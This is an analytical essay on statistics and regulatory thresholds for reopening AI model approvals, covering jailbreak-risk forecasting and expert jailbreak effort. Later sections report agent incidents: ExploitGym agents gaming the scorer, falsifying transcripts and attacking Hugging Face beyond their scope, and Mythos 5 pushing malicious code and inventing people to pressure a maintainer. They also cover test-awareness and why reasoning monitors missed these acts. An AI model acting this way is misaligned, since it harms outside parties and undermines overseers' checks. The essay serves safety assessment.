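A prompt that the model refuses today may work tomorrow. The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The developer can estimate it by sampling many answers, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An elicitation probability of 1 in 100 shows that the model came fairly close to the unwanted behaviour, which a single refusal would not show.

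Next they rescale each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher scores mean riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods, says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Emil Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then at the high end of the scores

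log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest query should be about a one-in-n case, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 2, and a developer has tested 1,000 queries:

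| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | More than 1 in 2 | Forecast |

With these numbers, a tester who samples one answer to each of the 1,000 queries has about a 98 percent chance of seeing no failure. But in a deployment a hundred times larger, somebody will probably type a query that produces a failure one time in three.

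Jones and colleagues can also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability will exceed a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky, because many small chances add up.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, they report that 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the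 other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these misses, however, both the forecast and the true value were tiny probabilities. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. They predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases.

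The forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source. The simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's answers, and the deployments are at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They hope that past traffic will be representative for many kinds of risk, but note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. When the forecasts are used for an approval, the assumption that both sets of queries come from the same source is the one most likely to fail, because a prompt that someone has spent a month improving is not a random draw from past traffic.

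### What later tests found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

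The forecast works only if the scores stay close to a straight line all the way out to deployment size and the test contains the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be riskiest. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this problem in a game in which a model has to keep a password secret. Prompts that a program had optimised against the model made up 0.32 percent of the total. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of 891 has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Attackers also shift the mix away from mild prompts, by an amount nobody can predict.

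They address this by retraining the model until the forecast fits it. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the model leak the password less. They warn that a model can learn to score well on a risk measure without becoming safer, so they checked whole replies as well as first words. Among 8,064 replies sampled from each version of one model, the original leaked the password in 388 and the retrained version in none. The models were small and the tasks mostly artificial, but anyone who wanted to use the technique in a safety case would need separate measurements of this kind.

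Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They could predict average and worst-case harm on untested queries by applying extreme value theory to estimates for tested ones. They also show that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

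To avoid sampling 10,000 answers to every query, Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model deliberately made less safe. They weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This lets them estimate the original model's failure probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate such probabilities, which could be used as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

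But Angell and colleagues also found that an innocuous rewording can change a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and an attacker can use another. Developers can use the forecasting method to predict that ordinary growth in use will bring out a failure that testing missed, but they shouldn't treat its forecasts as an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

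### Hours of expert work

If the failure rate under attack depends mostly on whether anyone has found a working input, it makes sense to measure how hard that input is to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safety rules that work for a wide range of harmful requests.

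AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of the more resistant model. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested.

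A ratio of 40 between two search times may not be conclusive, because search times may vary a lot. If they vary as much as the waiting time for a random failure, and each figure comes from one search, two equally resistant models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5 percent of the time. A single six-hour search would likewise be compatible with an average anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. Experts' search times probably vary less than this, because experts bring experience from one model to the next, but a safety case that relies on expert hours should include the number of teams that tried.

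In later tests, some attacks also succeeded within hours. In spring 2026, AISI's red team (people who attack a system to test it) took about six hours to defeat the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Digital Today reported. The method worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to launch, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card. Some took only hours, though the testers had far more access than an ordinary user would.

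The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a red-teamer describes a model whose safeguards took his team about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Companies have sensibly concentrated their protection on the most dangerous requests, so no single time describes a model. The same team needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

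FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests attacks on four leading models under identical conditions and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000. That figure is a lower bound from one set of attacks. It doesn't contradict AISI's finding, because AISI's experts had more time and better access when they got past GPT-5.6's safeguards.

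Safeguards seem to be getting stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But expert time could become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength if machines take over the search, because a program may need very little effort to break a safeguard that takes a specialist a day. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

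Expert hours measure only the effort needed for the first success. Later uses take almost no effort until the developer blocks the attack, so six hours of work spread over 1,000 users comes to about 20 seconds each. Expert hours are more useful alongside the probability of failure once the attack exists and the time the developer takes to stop it.

### Can anyone put a probability on an adversary?

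Even a perfect estimate of the cost would not show how many people will try. Terrorism experts have argued about this for years. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism much as an engineer would assess a reactor. Its analysts built an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step from the choice of a pathogen to the number of casualties. Intelligence experts supplied the probabilities for the terrorists' choices, and the analysts multiplied the probabilities along the branches to get a risk for each pathogen.

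A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method in 2008 and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. One of the committee's main objections was that the method treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against the pathogen at the top of the list, a group that notices will choose another. An analyst who leaves the probabilities unchanged will overestimate how much the vaccine helps. The committee wanted models in which terrorists observe the country's defences and pursue their own goals.

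Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that the probabilities can mislead even when the experts are unbiased and well calibrated, because attackers can research their options before choosing and may know things the defender doesn't.

If a guard forgets to lock each of a building's 20 doors one night in ten, independently of the others, a burglar who picks a door at random has a 10 percent chance of getting in. A burglar who tries every door gets in whenever at least one is unlocked, which happens on 88 percent of nights. A manager who uses the 10 percent figure, which is correct for each door, to estimate the second burglar's chance of getting in would be too low by a factor of almost nine.

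Brown and Cox recommend defences that work acceptably across a range of probabilities that attackers might act on, rather than the defence that is best for one estimate. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how wide to make the range.

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out in 2009, still uses probabilities but gets them by simulating attackers instead of asking an expert how likely an attack is. The defender takes one possible defence and describes what attackers might want, believe and have the resources to do, with probabilities for each possibility. A computer draws one attacker from this description, works out that attacker's best move against the defence, and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose each attack becomes its probability. The defender then does the same for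 every other defence and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

For example, a developer might estimate that out of 100 people who want to misuse its model, 70 would spend up to $1,000, 25 up to $10,000, and 5 up to $100,000. A safeguard that costs $1,200 to defeat leaves 30 people able to attack. If the developer raises the cost to $14,000, only 5 remain. But if a rival's model offers the same help for $1,200, the other 25 may go there. If they all do, the developer's own risk falls by five-sixths but the public's risk stays the same.

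This answers the committee's complaint, because the probabilities now change with the defence. It only partly answers Brown and Cox, because an analyst can allow for attackers who know more but can't list a route that only the attackers have thought of. The split of 70, 25 and 5 is also a guess, as the figure for pilots was in the 737 Max analysis. It's a better kind of guess, because investigators can learn something about attackers' budgets and can easily try other splits. It still isn't precise enough to justify reporting the result to two decimal places.

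Deciding to reopen an approval requires less evidence than either side of this dispute is trying to provide. If a safety case includes the claim that defeating a safeguard takes weeks of expert work, and someone defeats it in an afternoon, the claim is false no matter how many people intend to attack.

### Safety engineering or security?

Some people who work on AI safety go further and conclude that intelligent opposition moves a problem from safety engineering into security. For example, computers often add a 32-bit check number, called a checksum, to a message so that the recipient can detect damage. Random garbling gets past a good checksum only about once in four billion times, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum and get past the check every time. To stop that person, the sender needs a digital signature, which nobody can produce without a secret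 key.

An attacker also weakens redundancy. Two filters may rarely miss the same harmful request in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for a wording that both miss and, having found one, can use it every time. Multiplying the filters' small miss rates therefore makes layered protection look safer than it is against an attacker.

The claim is right about which calculations fail, but safety engineering can still be useful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask whether common-mode failure analysis could help to assess the guardrails around AI models. An engineer can ask what the two filters share without knowing a failure rate. If they come from the same base model and read the same text, one wording may well defeat both. A limit on what the agent can delete doesn't depend on the text, so clever wording won't defeat it.

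It seems strange to call any number of severe harms above zero acceptable, so McDermid and colleagues also propose counting each activation of a guardrail as an incident. Because several guardrails have to fail before anyone is harmed, the developer could set targets for these activations and still keep the risk acceptable. This works only while the guardrails detect the attacks, because an attack that gets past all of them isn't counted.

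Security engineers usually measure how much searching an attack requires. Guessing a 128-bit key takes about 10^38 tries, more than any attacker could make. Language models have no comparable guarantee, so estimates of the effort needed to break them come from people who have tried. Failures can still be triggered by chance when a model is under attack, so a developer needs ordinary failure counts as well as attack tests.

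### Triggers that need no failure rate

Security regulators have had to write rules for flaws that few people, if any, have exploited yet. In December 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued such guidance for medical devices already on the market. The FDA asks manufacturers to judge a vulnerability by its exploitability and by how severely it could harm a patient. It acknowledges that the probability of an attack is very hard to estimate. Conventional practice would be to assume a reasonable worst case or to set the probability to one. The FDA accepts both approaches but suggests scoring exploitability on factors such as whether an attacker can act remotely and how complex the attack is.

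If the remaining risk to patients from a vulnerability is unacceptable, the FDA calls it uncontrolled and expects the manufacturer to fix the vulnerability as quickly as possible, even if no one has been hurt. Manufacturers normally have to report such fixes. The FDA waives this requirement if the vulnerability has caused no known deaths or serious injuries, the company warns its customers within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60, and the company belongs to an organisation that shares information about threats.

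In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States, because someone nearby with commercially available equipment could have changed a pacemaker's settings, drained its battery or made it pace the heart wrongly. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed. Patients kept their pacemakers and could have the software updated in about three minutes during a clinic visit.

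Only the fix had a measured failure rate. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated that 0.003 percent of devices would stop working altogether, or about 14 if every patient had the update. A regulator who counted only observed harm would have compared 14 expected losses with zero attacks and would not have updated the pacemakers. The FDA judged that the vulnerability needed correcting, but advised patients and doctors to discuss whether and when to update.

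Since November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a standard identification number and a clear remedy, and if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it or tried to exploit it in the wild. A published demonstration that an attack is possible isn't enough. A 2021 directive required civilian federal agencies to fix newer flaws in the catalogue within two weeks by default and older ones within six months.

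The agency waits because there are so many flaws. When it set up the catalogue, it estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of all known vulnerabilities. An agency that tried to fix everything at once would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody was using. But waiting means that somebody has to be the first target. That may be acceptable for an office printer, but it is much harder to justify for a pacemaker, which helps to explain why the FDA doesn't wait.

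The reporting duty in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which began on 11 September 2026, also depends on confirmed exploitation. A manufacturer of a product with digital elements must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in it. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. One reliable case triggers the duty, so the manufacturer doesn't need to estimate how many customers the attackers have reached. The duty covers only reporting, and the authorities still have to decide what else to do.

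Flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing don't trigger this duty. If a similar rule covered AI safeguards, a single criminal's success would trigger it, but a government team could defeat every protection on a model in six hours without doing so.

The US government seems to have acted on a much lower bar in 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak, limited to a narrow range of cyber requests, led the government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch. A general rule triggered by any jailbreak would reopen every approval on the first day, because AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A workable trigger would have to depend on what the jailbreak unlocks and how hard it is to find, much as the FDA's guidance depends on severity and exploitability.

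## Failures that depend on the system's own aims

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company. Later that month, Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners, tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In both cases, the agents arrived at the harmful steps while trying to finish a task that testers had set, and nobody had tricked them into misbehaving. Whether a model takes such steps can depend on how it interprets its situation, and testers can count failures only in the situations they think to create.

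### Telling a strategic failure from other kinds

A strategic failure depends on the system's own aims and on what it takes its situation to be, neither of which requires consciousness. An aim here is an outcome that the system keeps working towards when one route to it is blocked. The system takes its situation to be a test if signs of a test change what it does. Someone else can supply the aim, as when a model will do anything to finish the task it was given. An aim that persisted from one task to the next would be more worrying, because it could give a model a reason to behave well in every test until its developer released it.

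Suppose an agent at a hospital deletes a database of patient records. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a file the agent read, the agent may have misunderstood which old records the hospital wanted cleared out, or it may have typed the wrong name by mistake. In a strategic failure, the agent would have deleted the records because this was the quickest way to get rid of an error message and nothing suggested that anyone would check.

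Investigators can test these explanations by restarting the session shortly before the deletion, changing one thing, and letting the agent continue many times. If an attacker caused the failure, removing the hidden text should stop it. If the agent misunderstood its instructions, a clearer instruction should stop it. A plain error should seldom recur. But if the agent still deletes the records after being told which ones matter, and mostly stops after being told that an engineer reads every command, the failure is strategic.

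Anthropic used similar replays to study incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so a misunderstanding probably explains much of that failure.

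Misunderstanding explains less of Mythos 5's behavior in another of these incidents. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while maintaining in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. In replays, clearer signs that the situation was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

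### Why a clean record may prove little

The argument for distrusting a clean record has three premises:

1. Copies of a model share their dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances.
2. A disposition may lead to action only when the model judges the situation suitable.
3. The clean record comes mostly from situations that the model judges unsuitable.

If all three are true, the copies would have produced much the same record with or without the disposition, so we can't tell from the record whether they have it.

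Copies of a model with identical weights probably share dispositions, at least when they have the same standing instructions and tools, and their behaviour varies with context, as expected. Most of the dispute is about why the record is clean.

Whether a situation is "suitable" for misbehavior can depend on the task as well as on whether the model is being watched. For example, a model may cheat only on tasks that it can't complete honestly. Testers who set only tasks it can do honestly would then never see it cheat, even if it doesn't know it is being tested.

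### Thirty thousand clean trials

An earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that a clean record barely counts against a flaw with a rare trigger. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before any trials, and q is the chance that an existing flaw shows in one trial, then after n independent clean trials

P(flaw, given n clean trials) = p(1 − q)^n / [p(1 − q)^n + (1 − p)]

Start with a 5 percent chance of a flaw and observe 30,000 clean trials. If the flaw shows once in 10,000 trials, a flawed model would get through all of them with probability e^(−3), which is also about 5 percent. So the chance of a flaw is now

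0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 percent. If the flaw shows only once in 10 million trials under test, a flawed model would pass 99.7 percent of the time, and the chance of a flaw stays at 4.99 percent.

An accidental failure with a rare trigger is rare in use as well as in testing, but a strategic failure may be rare only in testing. Suppose a flawed model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 sessions that it classifies as suitable for misbehavior, and never in other sessions. Then only the test sessions it classifies as suitable count as exposure.

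| Share of the 30,000 trials judged suitable | Trials that count | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3.8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 4.9 percent |
| None | 0 | 5 percent |

A reviewer who applies the rule of three to all 30,000 trials gets an upper bound of 1 failure in 10,000 sessions. If only 300 of the trials count as suitable situations, the bound for those situations is 1 in 100. The reviewer doesn't know which row of the table applies.

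The measured failure rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found seven runs in which a model had broken into outside systems in this way, or about one in 69 million. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, all from security tests in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, had found six of those seven runs, or about one in 23,500.

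Neither figure applies to a model that has internet access and a task it can't solve within the rules. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise of that kind, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs.

### Do models recognise tests and act differently?

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. Taken at face value, this only slightly weakens the evidence from a clean record. If 29 percent of the 30,000 trials are excluded, 21,300 remain. For a flaw that shows once in 10,000 of the remaining trials, a clean record still lowers the chance that the model has the flaw to 0.6 percent.

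The figure is less reassuring if the model also recognises tests without leaving a trace, or if it mainly recognises the tests that probe for dangerous behaviour. A model may also suspect a test without acting differently. To find out whether suspicion changes its behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same.

Anthropic did something similar when it asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about the malicious package. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. But its answers were inconsistent, and the experiment covered only what the model admitted, not whether it would attack.

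Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The fresh copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. Apparently the model could recognise a real system, but the copy with a task to finish kept choosing the interpretation that let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Its measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggest that some of the model's statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did.

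These findings support the premise that a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets its situation, though the direction is unexpected. Unlike the driver in the earlier example, who behaves well where he sees a camera, Mythos 5 did harm while asserting that it was in an exercise. If that assertion had permitted the harm, security exercises would make the model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use.

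The results for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are harder to interpret. In the simulated exercise, they took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this means for the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

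A test score can't settle that disagreement. Imagine one model that attacks in 30 percent of such situations, whatever it suspects. Another suspects in half of the tests that somebody is grading its conduct, behaves well in those, and attacks in 60 percent of the others. Both score 30 percent, but the second would attack twice as often in use if it suspected nothing there. (A model can believe that a network is simulated without suspecting that its conduct is under examination, so the newer models' remarks about simulation don't rule this out.)

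Gaps in pre-release testing are enough to explain why nobody foresaw the July incidents, whether or not the model recognised tests. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, and the model had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

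### The attack on Hugging Face

After the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on site.

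OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many of the agents assigned to those programs tried to fool the automatic scorer instead. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

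The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, about 2 percent of all the agents took part. The share was 58 percent among agents that used the message board, and over 90 percent among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

Agents could join at a rate of 90 percent without influencing one another. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model. If 533 copies each decided independently, with a 90 percent chance of joining, about 480 would join. Studies have found correlated errors between copies that never communicate, so we would expect some agreement even without influence.

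The timing is better evidence that the agents influenced one another. One agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then dropped other work to pursue it. Most of them would probably not have found the opportunity on their own. Wijk and colleagues also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. A nuclear analyst would see both a shared cause, in the model's weights, and a cascade from agent to agent.

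For estimating a rate, the 700 attackers are therefore much closer to one event than to 700, and we can hardly tell from one event how often such a thing would happen again.

Communication also made the group more capable. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. The beta-factor and alpha-factor models don't account for this, because they describe components such as pumps, which gain no new abilities by failing together.

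At least one agent refused to take part because it concluded that the activity was malicious. Most of the agents had identical weights, so refusals show that context and chance still affected their behavior. But refusals offer little protection, because a copy that refuses doesn't stop the others. If each of the 533 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of joining, the chance that at least one would join would be 99.5 percent.

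Nobody has rerun the episode with communication blocked, so the size of communication's effect is unknown. One researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and agents on the board may have taken requests from others as instructions. If so, they partly misunderstood their task. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

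The agents also acted on a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. At least 20 percent expressed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain falsified entries. The falsifications that the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they meant to trick the scorer, not people. Even so, regulators of pumps and aircraft engines don't have this problem, because those machines can't alter their own maintenance logs.

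The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any.

### Ten runs in 122, and 83 percent of replays

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The models had open internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world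 harm.

The combined figure of 8 percent hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent |

If AISI had run the five other models twice as often, with the same result, the combined share would have dropped to 6 percent without any change in Mythos 5. For Mythos 5 alone, the usual 95 percent interval is about 11 to 35 percent. This interval is too narrow because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

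On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published a closer examination of the incident, Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI in a separate account (2026). According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript, and the model began the attack in 83 percent of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent.

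The figure of 10 in 122 counts whole runs, from the start, across seven models and several kinds of unsanctioned action. The 83 percent is a conditional failure probability for one model, one kind of attack and one moment in one run. Ignoring other routes to the attack, the two kinds of figure fit together like this:

P(attack in a run) = P(reaching such a point) × P(attack, once there)

If the attack on the software project happened in one of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, then roughly one run in 36 would have reached a point like the one Anthropic replayed, since dividing 1/43 by 0.83 gives about 1/36. An attack can therefore be rare per run and still very likely once a run has reached that point.

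Anthropic had good reason to study this point, because an attack had followed it. For the same reason, the 83 percent can't be taken as the rate of attack in a typical session. A thousand more replays would give a more precise estimate of the chance of attack at this point, but no information about other points. Similarly, the comparison between models fairly tests what each model does in that position, but it doesn't show how often the other three would have reached it by themselves.

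Changes to the replayed material had much more effect before an attack began than after. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack to warn of harm to real people, the share of replays with an attack fell from 83 to 13 percent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays. Explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5 percent. Anthropic calls the effect momentum, because the model kept concluding from its own progress notes that the plan was sound.

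A copy's conditional failure probability depends on how far it has already gone, as well as on the weights and the trigger. Momentum is one reason that behavior in short sessions poorly predicts behavior in long ones.

### What the objections leave standing

Several facts make these incidents less alarming, starting with flaws in the tests. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as necessary for success. Agents in ordinary use arguably seldom face such conditions, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

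This objection concerns the source of the clean record, and it could mean that the situations that prompt this behavior are rare in use too. If so, a clean record from ordinary sessions is a fair guide to more ordinary sessions, but the agent would still have the disposition. AISI notes that in some runs the agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Users also set impossible tasks and grant the wrong permissions, though usually not during a simulated break-in.

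None of the three premises is about safeguards, so the missing safeguards are a separate issue. Safeguards affect whether a disposition leads to harm. If an approval covers the model together with its filters, a test without the filters doesn't test what was approved. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. An approval might therefore remain valid after a failure of this kind, if it is based on good evidence about the filters.

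Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation shares the model's mistake when that account is wrong, so it adds little protection in those cases.

The models may have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. This would make the failure a plain error rather than a strategic one, and it challenges the premise that the model's judgement of its situation selected the behaviour. In support of this explanation, a warning before the attack cut the rate from 83 to 13 percent, which is hard to explain if Mythos 5 was indifferent to harming real people. AISI also said in its first report that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

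But error can't be the whole explanation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" but kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. In AISI's later experiments, according to Kumari, the model kept attempting attacks after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people with no connection to the test, and it often acknowledged the risk first. Anthropic had blamed mistaken beliefs for its own incidents in July, and has since said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

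Nobody has shown that these models have stable aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents it reviewed. Infobae reports the same conclusion about aims in the attack on the software project. The premise of shared dispositions requires only a tendency that recurs when the circumstances recur. The behavior recurred in 83 percent of replays, which is good evidence of such a tendency, but these cases do not support the stronger claim that every copy has the same hidden goal.

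The incidents don't support the idea that a model behaves well under test in order to be released. If a flaw appeared once in 10 million trials under test but once in 1,000 sessions outside testing, either the model would be doing something like that or the tests would almost never create the conditions that trigger the flaw. The second explanation has much better evidence, and developers can address it. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a security exercise with no permitted solution.

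## Which reopening thresholds still make sense for AI models

Regulators and developers have to choose a reopening threshold before they know what kind of failure will occur. A threshold that works for random failures may never trip on a strategic one, and one designed for attackers may trip on the day of release. The table compares six candidates. "Good" means the threshold would usually trip when an approval needs another look, and seldom otherwise.

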